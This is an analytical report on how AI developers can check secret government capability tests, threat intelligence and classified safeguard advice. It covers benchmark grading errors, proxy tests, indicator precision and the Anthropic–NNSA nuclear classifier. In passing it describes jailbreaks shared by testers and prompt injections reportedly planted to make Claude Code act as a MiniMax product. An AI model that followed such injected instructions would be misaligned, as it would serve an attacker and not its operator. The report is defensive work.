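The calculation also assumes that the grading is right. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects every correct answer on 2 of the 20 tasks. The model could then pass only the other 18, and it passed 9 of them, so its estimated true rate is 50%, which is exactly on the threshold. This estimate assumes that those two tasks are about as hard as the rest.

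A grader can also be too lenient. If it accepted two incomplete answers among the nine passes, the model completed only seven tasks, or 35%. A developer that suspects grading errors can't assume that fixing them would move the score in the direction it wants.

More attempts would move the score further. Suppose the model had one attempt at each task, and that 6 of the 11 tasks it failed are ones it can solve 20% of the time. With four more independent attempts, its chance of solving each of those six would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. It would probably pass three or four more tasks, which would raise its score to 60% or 65%, above the threshold.

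If the model had already used ten attempts per task to reach 9 of 20, its chance of success on a single attempt would be only about 6%, assuming the tasks are equally hard and the attempts independent.

The testers' effort to get the best out of a model, called elicitation, can matter just as much. A commenter from Epoch AI wrote under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had announced two FrontierMath scores for each of its models o3 and o3-mini, one at most 10% and the other at least 25%. Epoch's test of o3-mini gave 11%, and the commenter did not know how OpenAI had reached the higher scores. Epoch later wrote that such differences could come from better software around the model, more computing power, or a different subset of the problems. In November 2025, Epoch raised its limit on how much text a model could process by a factor of ten, because models kept reaching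 the old limit.

In the hypothetical, better tools that helped the model finish two more tasks would raise its score to 55%. A limit of 50% is therefore incomplete unless the agency also specifies the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, and the developer should ask for these details.

Tests with human users raise a similar problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. Yet the models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Such a test may fairly show what an untrained person could do with a model, but it can understate what the model could do for an expert.

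### Proxy tests

A proxy test is an unrestricted test that the developer builds to measure roughly what the secret test measures. The developer writes tasks that fit the originator's description, such as attacks on known flaws in web software, and matches the secret test's number of attempts, tools, computing budget and scoring rule as closely as it can. Task writers should work from wording the originator has approved, since tasks based on restricted details may be restricted too.

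Someone should solve every task before the model sees it, to check that the grader accepts a correct answer. The developer should also write down in advance which scores would fit the originator's finding. Otherwise it will be tempted to call almost any result a match.

The tasks need to be about as hard as the model can manage. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, although some still separate stronger models from weaker ones. The statistical model that CAISI uses to combine benchmarks shows why. It gives a model of ability θ the following chance of completing a task of difficulty δ:

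chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and raising its ability by one unit raises that chance to 73%. When its ability is already four units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A proxy test made of easy tasks would therefore give nearly the same score to two models that perform very differently on the secret test.

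If the model does well on a suitable proxy, the originator's finding becomes more plausible, and the developer can use the proxy to test its safeguards. But the developer has not reproduced the finding. If the model does badly, the proxy may be harder than the secret test, the developer may have put less work into elicitation, or the originator may be wrong. The developer can't tell which from the proxy score alone.

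### Comparing several models

A proxy is more convincing if it ranks several models in the same order as the secret test. Researchers do not appear to have published a dedicated study of how well public proxies predict results on private government tests. The nearest evidence is in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which includes a public software engineering test, SWE-bench Verified, and one that CAISI built and has not released, PortBench.

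| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them are very different. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 percentage points on the public test and by 34 on the private one. If an agency set a 50% threshold on PortBench, two of these models would be above it and two below. A developer with only the public scores, which all fall between 73% and 81%, could not work out where that threshold was.

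It is also fairly weak evidence if two tests rank four models in the same order. Four models can finish in 24 orders, so two unrelated tests would agree completely about 4% of the time. Real tests usually agree more often than that, even when they measure different skills, because a much stronger model tends to do better at almost everything. The comparison is more informative when the models are close in general ability and differ in the specific skill that the secret test measures.

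The choice of proxy also matters. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a public mathematics competition and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%, the reverse of their order on PortBench. Both results could be right, because mathematics and software engineering are different skills.

Most developers would have to make this comparison with their own models, because testers usually will not show them a competitor's private results. A developer could ask the originator to also run two or three of the developer's older models on the secret test, and then check whether its proxy ranks them in the same order. Those scores would reveal little about the questions.

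### Results that would contradict the finding

So far the developer has mostly looked for signs that the finding is right. It should also decide which results would count against the finding, and then try to get them.

How hard it is to check a secret test's result depends on what the agency claims. If the agency reports that a model can't break into a certain kind of server, one verified break-in on the developer's own test servers of that kind contradicts the report. If the agency reports that the model can break in, the developer's failed attempts are much weaker evidence against the report, because the developer may not have found the right prompts or tools.

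If the developer makes 30 independent attempts at one task and all of them fail, the model's true success rate on that task, with those prompts and tools, could still be nearly 10%. That might be good enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

Failures are stronger evidence when the developer has made the task easier. If the agency reports that the model finds a flaw and exploits it without help, the developer could tell the model where the flaw is and ask it only to write the exploit. If skilled staff still can't get the model to succeed on a range of such tasks, the developer has good reason to ask the agency how the model completed the whole task. The agency might have used better tools, or its grader might have counted a crashed server as a break-in.

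A developer has a commercial reason to prefer results that clear its model, so it should give the checking to people whose bonuses don't depend on the release date. It should also send the originator all the results, including those that support the finding.

### Errors in carefully made tests

Two benchmarks show that a test written and reviewed by experts can still contain many faulty questions, which agencies may find hard to believe.

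Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12.

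Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* repeats Epoch's statement that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A developer checking only rank agreement would probably have missed the errors. The errors could still have mattered a great deal if the developer was using a fixed threshold, because a correction that raises every score can push models over the threshold without changing their order.

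One of Epoch's public sample problems shows how such an error can stay hidden. The problem contained a mistake in its wording, and several models correctly answered the question as written. The grader marked them wrong because the answer key matched the question Epoch had meant to ask.

The second benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, the public test in the table above. OpenAI created it in 2024 to fix an older benchmark's problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws.

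Many of the flawed tasks had graders that required details not available to the model. In one, the grader checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function another name.

OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have the opposite problem, with graders so lenient that incomplete work can pass. Human reviewers considered this the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review.

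A developer can't apply any of these rates to a classified test. The 59.4% comes from tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tasks are especially likely to be in that group. That rate represents about 82 faulty tasks, so if the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

The tests also differ in how they were made. SWE-bench takes its tasks and graders from old changes to public software, and the programmers who wrote the graders were not trying to test AI models. A hacking test can hide a string on a server and count the break-in only if the model finds it, which leaves less room for the grader to reject a correct answer. It can still fail, for example if the server crashes or the model can reach the string without breaking in. Nobody outside the government knows how carefully officials checked the classified test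 under Executive Order 14409.

The audits give developers a good reason to ask how an agency checks its tasks. The agency could confirm, without revealing any questions, that someone other than the author solved each task and that the grader accepted the solution. It could also say whether anyone reviewed the tasks that every model failed. A developer can't do these checks itself because they require reading the questions, as the auditors in both cases had to do.

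### Why testers keep questions secret anyway

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also contains good evidence for keeping tests secret. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks, which means each had seen part of the benchmark in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so for one task when given only its ID number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included information from the software's release notes that was not in the instructions.

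Publishing a benchmark can make its errors harder to notice, because a model that has memorized the expected answer can pass a faulty task. On a test that models have never seen, the same fault would more likely show up as a failure.

DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark of October 2026, holds back questions to keep models from learning the test. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that also tests models on data they have not seen, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The programme is starting with image analysis, so it will not yet help a developer check a finding about hacking or chemistry.

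CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation suggests how much the choice of tests can matter. DeepSeek's self-reported results put V4 Pro about level with models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it closer to a model released eight months earlier. The gap could arise because the model had memorised public tests, or because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which removes one possible source of bias.

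The main objection to secrecy is that it also hides faulty questions. Experts wrote DualChem's questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, but FrontierMath also had expert review and still contained errors. The best model got about a third of DualChem's questions wrong, perhaps because it did not know enough chemistry or because some of the answer keys are wrong. There is no evidence of faulty keys, but a developer whose model scored badly cannot rule them out.

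Another DualChem finding is easier to check. According to FedScoop, Scale found that models usually answered questions even after recognising that the information could be used for harm. A developer can write its own chemistry questions, ask its model to rate the risk of each one, and count how many the model answers despite rating them risky. It doesn't need Scale's answer keys, because this check doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

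Testers can also share part of a test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. The developer can then look for mistakes in the shared part, and the tester can compare the model's scores on the two parts. If the parts are equally hard, a score of 80% on the shared problems and 55% on the held-out ones would suggest that the model had learned the shared problems.

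Sharing test questions only helps if somebody checks them. OpenAI had access to most of those 300 problems, but Epoch was still correcting a large share of the benchmark in June 2026. For a classified test, a developer may be able to get only a few retired or sample tasks. These would at least show how the instructions and grader work, and a fault in one would be a reason to ask about the rest.

### What government testers say they share

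NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements does not specify which results a developer gets. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published under its earlier name, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) promised to set up clear channels for sharing information with private companies and others.

According to the trade association techUK (2024), UK AISI planned to keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and to publish selected results. UK AISI is not a regulator, and developers still decide whether to release their models. It has since explained that it can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. It has also said that its tests are not "government safety certificates", so a developer should not present a good result as one.

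Both institutes have worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' systems, according to UK AISI. CyberScoop reported that the companies gave government researchers access to models, training data and classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests or answers.

A developer can verify weaknesses in safeguards much more easily than scores on a secret test. If a tester shares a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block, the developer can run it to see whether it works, then run it again after changing the filter. A developer that can't get the questions behind a capability score should therefore still ask for working examples of any safeguard failures. The tester may be more willing to share these because the developer needs them to make repairs.

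## Checking threat intelligence when the sources are withheld

Threat intelligence mostly concerns what other people have done or plan to do. A developer can't rerun last month's theft or an informant's conversation the way it can rerun a jailbreak that a tester reports, so it has to judge the intelligence by its source, by the company's own records and by how well the indicators work.

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's public advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* accused six Chinese companies of copying US models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The executive summary does not explain how the agencies learned any of this.

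### Grading the source and the claim separately

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty system during the Second World War to grade reports. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the claim. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, applies it to cyber threat intelligence. These are the labels in *Admiralty Scale*, a version that threat-sharing software can attach to a report as a tag:

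| Source reliability | Claim credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An informant who is usually right might repeat a rumour that conflicts with everything else the agency knows, which would make the report B5. An unknown source can also make a claim that proves true. If a stranger emails a developer to say that a certain account is stealing data, the report starts as F6. If the developer then finds the theft in its own logs, the claim's rating rises to 1, but the stranger is still rated F because one correct tip is too little to judge their reliability.

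A US Army manual reproduced in *Intelligence source and information reliability* defines a grade of F as insufficient information to evaluate the source, who "may or may not be reliable". F is easy to misread as the worst grade, but a source with a history of invalid information gets an E.

The developer usually can't grade the original source, because the agency is protecting that person's identity. It can ask for the agency's two grades and keep its own record of how the agency's past warnings turned out. It should write down the grades separately from that record, because an agency with an excellent record may still pass on a warning from an informant it barely trusts when the possible harm is serious.

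### What "likely" and "moderate confidence" mean

US intelligence agencies have a common vocabulary for uncertainty. It comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued. According to the government's page *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director approved the standards again in June 2023. They assign a range of probabilities to each term:

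| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The distillation advisory describes the Chinese government as "likely" aware of the copying. If the advisory uses the word as the directive does, it puts the chance that the government did not know at 20% to 45%. It may not, because the directive binds intelligence agencies such as the NSA but not CISA, which isn't one, and exempts purely law enforcement information. A developer that receives a joint report should ask whether it follows the directive.

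Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the analysts' basis for a judgement is, including the amount and quality of their evidence. For example, an analyst could have high confidence that an attack has a roughly even chance of happening if several good sources report that the attackers are still undecided. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

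However, the directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so a developer that receives a finding with "moderate" confidence and no explanation, as in the invented intake record above, can't look up what "moderate" means. It can ask for what the directive tells analysts to provide: a description of the sources' access and possible bias, the age of the information, the assumptions behind the judgement, any plausible alternative explanations, and what new evidence would change the judgement. An agency can often answer some of these questions without identifying anyone.

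### Breaking the report into claims

A single paragraph of threat intelligence can contain several claims that need different evidence. The passage on DeepSeek in the distillation advisory contains at least three:

- DeepSeek collected answers from a list of named US models.
- It did so between late 2024 and mid-2025.
- It used the answers to train its R1 and V3 models.

The agencies' claim about the Chinese government is a fourth claim. A US developer may be able to confirm the first two from its logs, but it has little way to check how DeepSeek used the answers and no way to check what officials in Beijing knew. Confirming that the accounts existed should therefore barely change the developer's view of the government's role.

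Separating the claims also exposes inconsistencies. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied in mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September, which is not usually called mid-2025. The agencies also say that R1 came out in early 2025, so neither model could have helped train its first version. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, or they may have combined evidence from two periods.

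The central accusation could be true despite the mistake, which could still mislead anyone searching for evidence. If Anthropic searched its logs only up to mid-2025, it would find no customer traffic to Sonnet 4.5. The list also includes "GPT-4 Nano", which probably means GPT-4.1 nano. The developer should settle such details with the originator before searching.

### Searching the developer's own records

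Unusual claims are the easiest to check. According to the advisory, MiniMax used prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads) to try to trick Anthropic's Claude Code into acting as if it were a MiniMax product. Few customers would do that by accident, so finding such instructions in Anthropic's logs would be good evidence for the claim.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence. The agencies report that Chinese companies buy access through proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and through resellers whose systems automatically obscure details about the user. A search for Chinese internet addresses could easily miss these requests. Before relying on an empty result, the developer should run the same search on a period when it knows an attack took place. If the search misses that attack, the empty result means very little.

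The copying may also be spread across many accounts. Lawfare reports that Anthropic blamed Chinese labs for 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could reach. Checking accounts one at a time would probably miss many of the fraudulent ones, so the developer should also look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

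An employee who types a restricted indicator into the company's ordinary log-search tool may leave it in the search history, where colleagues outside the compartment can read it.

### Second sources and circular reporting

A second source helps only if it learned of the threat independently of the first. Circular reporting occurs when one source's claim reaches a reader through several channels and looks like confirmation.

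In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a contractor is stealing its model weights. The odds are 1:9. An agency then warns the developer about the contractor. Suppose the agency would be five times as likely to send this warning if the theft were real as if it were not. That number is the likelihood ratio, and the developer multiplies its odds by it:

1/9 × 5 = 5/9, or a probability of about 36%

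A week later, a security company sends the same warning. If the developer treats the warning as new evidence of equal strength, it multiplies by five again:

5/9 × 5 = 25/9, or a probability of about 74%

But if the security company heard about the contractor only from the agency, its warning adds no evidence, and the right estimate is still 36%. The developer might cancel the contract at 74%, but at 36% it would probably investigate quietly first.

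Sources can also partly overlap. If the security company relied on the agency's informant but also checked one server log itself, its warning might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The probability would then rise to about 45%.

The simplest check is to ask the sender of each of two reports whether both rest on the same source. A yes or no answer reveals little about the source, but under originator control the developer may need permission even to mention the first report to the second sender. Matching spelling mistakes, or the same odd selection of internet addresses, suggest that one report was copied from the other.

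The distillation advisory has three agencies' names on it, but it is one report. It may not be independent of the companies it warns. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed distillation attacks in February 2026, seven months before the advisory came out. If the agencies used what Anthropic had told them, Anthropic can't count the advisory as confirmation of its own findings.

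### Testing indicators on harmless accounts

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the advisory's signs of distillation, including accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts. A legitimate company that leaves AI agents working overnight could show the first two.

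Before acting on an indicator, the developer should test it on accounts it has good reason to believe are harmless, such as those of long-standing customers whose identity it has verified. The sample should include heavy automated users, since they are the most likely to trigger a false alarm.

Even a very low false positive rate can be too high. In a second hypothetical, a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. An indicator catches 80% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces 80 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is:

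80 / (80 + 1,000) = about 7%

The developer then adds a second, independent signal, such as payment details shared with a known malicious account. Requiring both signals keeps half the true alerts but only 1% of the false ones.

| Rule | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indicator alone | 80 | About 1,000 | 7% |
| The indicator plus an independent signal | 40 | About 10 | 80% |
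| The indicator plus a signal that keeps half of everything | 40 | About 500 | 7% |

The last row shows what can happen when the second signal mostly repeats the first. If the indicator flags accounts with no idle periods and the second signal flags high weekly usage, both will flag the same legitimate customers who use the service heavily.

The combined rule is more precise than the indicator alone, but it finds only 40 of the 100 malicious accounts. The developer might therefore use the combined rule to decide which accounts to suspend and the indicator alone to decide which to examine more closely.

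Precision depends on how common malicious accounts are, so one company's figure may not hold at another. If 10,000 of the million accounts were malicious, the same indicator would give 8,000 true alerts and 990 false ones, a precision of 89%.

The sample of harmless accounts also has to be large. If the developer tests 3,000 and the indicator flags none of them, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence, which is the rate that produced 1,000 false alerts. To show that there would be no more than about 10 false alerts, the developer would have to test roughly 300,000 harmless accounts, again with none flagged.

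### Acting on a report that may be wrong

A developer that is unsure about a report should prefer measures it can undo. It can watch the account more closely, limit the account's usage or ask the customer to verify their identity before it considers a suspension. It should keep the customer's data in case the suspicion is wrong.

Some measures are easier to undo for the developer than for the customer. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest that AI companies vary their answers to suspected copiers, limit the depth of reasoning, or send them to a weaker model without telling them. The developer can switch these measures off at once, but an innocent customer may already have used the worse answers. A customer who doesn't know about the change also can't complain, so the developer loses one of its best ways of finding false positives.

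With the hypothetical indicator, the developer would give about 1,000 innocent customers worse answers to frustrate 80 malicious ones. Secret measures make more sense for accounts that the second signal also flags, and staff should still review a random sample of those accounts.

Each indicator also needs an expiry date. An internet address may belong to somebody else next month, so a developer might keep it for only a few weeks. A file fingerprint stays accurate for longer because the file it identifies doesn't change, although attackers can stop using the file. On the expiry date, the developer should remove the indicator unless the originator renews it or it has recently detected a threat that staff confirmed.

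Finally, the developer should tell the originator how many alerts it confirmed, how many were false and how many it could not settle. Counts are usually enough, and they avoid giving customers' names to an agency. The developer should also report when an indicator matched nothing, but it shouldn't call that an error, since the attackers may have gone elsewhere. Without this feedback, the originator may keep sending the same faulty indicator to everyone.

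### The US government's record with shared indicators

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is the CISA system that passes cyber threat indicators between the government and companies under a 2015 law. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, examined the system's work in 2019 and 2020 (DHS OIG, 2022). The number of federal participants had reportedly grown by more than 15% and other participants by 13%, but CISA had made limited progress on quality. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the inspectors' conclusion that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". The inspectors relied partly on interviews with recipients, so their conclusion doesn't give AI developers a usable error rate.

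The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reports that AIS then fell from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the sharing of indicators fell by 93%. The inspector general attributed the drop in sharing to one federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Washington Times (2024). Most of the indicators had apparently depended on that agency. A company that received that agency's warnings directly and treated AIS as a second source might have been counting the same evidence twice.

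Other inspectors were more positive. According to Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain*, the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments judged sharing under the 2015 law adequate but found barriers. Both conclusions can be right, since agencies can share plenty of information and still send some indicators that are hard to use.

These findings are several years old. The most recent review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found that CISA had met the law's requirements but had no final plan for AIS after the law expired. HSToday's *OIG* adds that the review covered 2023 and 2024 and that CISA classified its indicators properly. A developer that wants to use AIS should first ask CISA whether the system is still running and which legal protections for companies still apply.

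An older experiment tested whether classified indicators help companies with their own defences. In May 2011, the Pentagon began a pilot that used NSA "signatures", or fingerprints of malicious code, to protect defence contractors. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the programme monitored traffic passing through certain internet carriers to the contractors. The carriers handled the NSA data.

The Pentagon commissioned Carnegie Mellon University to study the results. According to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, the researchers concluded that carriers could be trusted with the NSA's data and that the government did not need to monitor private networks directly. But the early signatures were "stale when deployed". The measures particularly helped companies with less mature defences, which suggests that a large AI developer with a strong security team would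 gain less than a start-up. The comparison is loose, because malicious code in 2011 was a different problem from the misuse of AI models today.

The press coverage of the study shows how one source can look like two. OODA Loop's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* (2012) and the Benton Institute's page give the same account because both reproduce a Washington Post article. Someone who found both would still have only the Post's report of what the study found.

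### Sharing among AI developers

AI developers now also warn one another. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the Forum, an industry body, arranged in March 2025. Under it, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attackers and their methods, and dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that three of these companies were also using the Forum to detect distillation.

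The agreement settles some questions that government rules leave open. Members may use what they receive to improve safeguards, monitoring and safety tests. They may also use it for safety-specific model development, including generating artificial training examples to fix known safety gaps. A developer therefore has a much clearer right to train against a jailbreak received from another member than against the same jailbreak received in a CUI report.

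Warnings from competitors can be good second sources, because each company sees different traffic. But they only count as separate observations if each company noticed the accounts independently. If Google sends Anthropic a list of accounts and Anthropic flags them because they are on the list, the two companies still have only one observation. Members should therefore record who noticed an account first and whether anyone had told them where to look.

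It's hard to judge how well the arrangement works. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks, and that these supported efforts to improve safety. It gives no figures on how much members shared or how often the information was wrong. The Forum warns that badly designed sharing can overwhelm members with "low-value noise", meaning information without context or clear relevance. The complaint about AIS was similar.

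In an April 2026 memo, the White House promised to share information with US AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, according to Security Management. The September advisory shared such information publicly, but a developer might also receive a restricted version with the account names and addresses it would need for a proper search.

Some AI incidents leave nothing to put in an indicator. In August 2026, members of an alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that failures by AI agents are often behavioural, with "no signature to match". To check for such a failure, a developer would have to recreate the situation and watch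 what its own agents do. This is closer to building a proxy test than to searching logs.

### Fingerprint lists that nobody may check against the originals

Technology companies have long used hashes, or digital fingerprints, as indicators of known child sexual abuse images and videos. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, gives companies a list of these hashes. Possessing the originals is a crime, so a company can't ask for a picture to check whether it belongs on the list. An AI developer can use the hashes to screen uploads or training data.

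Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* describes matching these fingerprints as one of the most widely used ways to find known abuse images. The software computes a fingerprint for each file and compares it with the list. An exact fingerprint almost never matches the wrong file, but it misses cropped or resized copies. A perceptual fingerprint changes only slightly when the picture does, so the software reports a match when two fingerprints are close enough. The company or its supplier sets this limit. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also more harmless pictures.

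False matches can come from a bad entry on the list or from the matching software. For example, a company that scanned one billion harmless images with software that wrongly matches one in a million would get about 1,000 false matches, even if every entry on the list were correct.

An outside company has checked NCMEC's list. In late 2023, nine moderators from the outsourcing company Concentrix (2024) went through all 538,922 images and videos on it at an NCMEC facility. Each item had two independent reviews against the federal legal definition. The moderators found 59 exceptions, or about one in 9,100:

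- 50 did not meet the definition.
- 5 were cartoons or anime that did not meet it.
- 2 were damaged videos that would not play.
- 2 showed people who could have been children or adults.

NCMEC reported removing all 59 within five business days.

This is unusually good evidence for a list that its users can't inspect, because the auditors checked every item instead of a sample. But judging by the published figures, they worked very quickly. Nine people completed about 1.08 million reviews, two per item, in eight working weeks, while spending 40% to 65% of their time reviewing. Assuming eight-hour days, they spent roughly four to six seconds on each review, and more than half the items were videos. The moderators may have seen many similar items side by side, and a glance may often be enough. But Concentrix did not report planting harmless images among the real ones to test whether moderators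 would notice them at that speed.

NCMEC also chose the auditor, Concentrix, and trained the company's moderators to use the review systems, but it gave no direction once the audit began. Concentrix did the work for free, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*, so it did not depend on a fee from NCMEC.

The audit checked whether the images and videos were illegal. Concentrix did not report recalculating the fingerprints or testing any matching software, so a company still has to measure its own false matches. It can run the list against a large set of pictures it knows are harmless and, where the law allows, have trained staff review the matches on its own service.

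The result also applies only to the list as it stood in 2023. NCMEC told Google that it gives companies more than five million fingerprints through a separate platform for non-profit groups, and described that material as "triple-vetted". The 59 exceptions don't measure how many of those fingerprints are wrong, or how many of any that NCMEC has added to its own list since the audit.

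## Building safeguards on classified advice

Fingerprint lists work because a company only has to recognise files that somebody has already found. Dangerous questions are harder to list because users can word the same request in many ways. If an agency knows which questions about nuclear weapons should worry a developer, but its reasons are classified, they need a description of those questions that the developer is allowed to read and that a filter can apply to new conversations.

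The best-documented attempt is a filter that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced it in August 2025.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the filter

In April 2024, NNSA staff began trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to share dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same way. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic did not disclose the results.

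After a year of testing, the two sides started on the filter. Anthropic describes the work roughly as follows:

1. The NNSA drew on its testing to write a list of indicators that separate possible weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.
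3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, meaning prompts made for the test instead of taken from users.
4. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results. The NNSA confirmed that the scores matched the intended labels.
5. Anthropic revised the filter in response to the NNSA's comments, and they repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic deployed the filter on a percentage of Claude's traffic.

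Synthetic prompts were useful because the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 synthetic prompts.

Anthropic has not said what level the NNSA chose for the list. Permission to share the list with one company's team is much narrower than permission to publish it, so other developers can't assume that Anthropic is allowed to send them a copy.

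### What the test results show

The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful synthetic prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Missed harmful conversations and false alarms are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because it first described the missed 5.2% as harmless conversations that the filter had wrongly flagged.

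Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but the percentages are enough to work out the mix. Every error was a missed harmful prompt. These misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so if h is the harmful share:

h × 5.2% = 3.8%, which gives h = 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73%

A filter that labelled every prompt harmful would have scored 73% for accuracy on this test, because 73% of its prompts were harmful. In real traffic, where harmful conversations are rare, a filter that labelled everything harmless would score nearly 100%. Overall accuracy mostly reflects the mix of prompts, so a developer should look separately at how often the filter misses harmful prompts and how often it flags harmless ones.

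If there were 300 prompts, about 81 were harmless. (Exactly 300 would not quite produce the published percentages. A test with 12 misses among 231 harmful prompts and no errors among 85 harmless ones would, so the assumption is close enough.) Zero errors among 81 is encouraging, but the test was small. When a test of n cases produces no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is about 3/n:

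3 / 81 = about 3.7%

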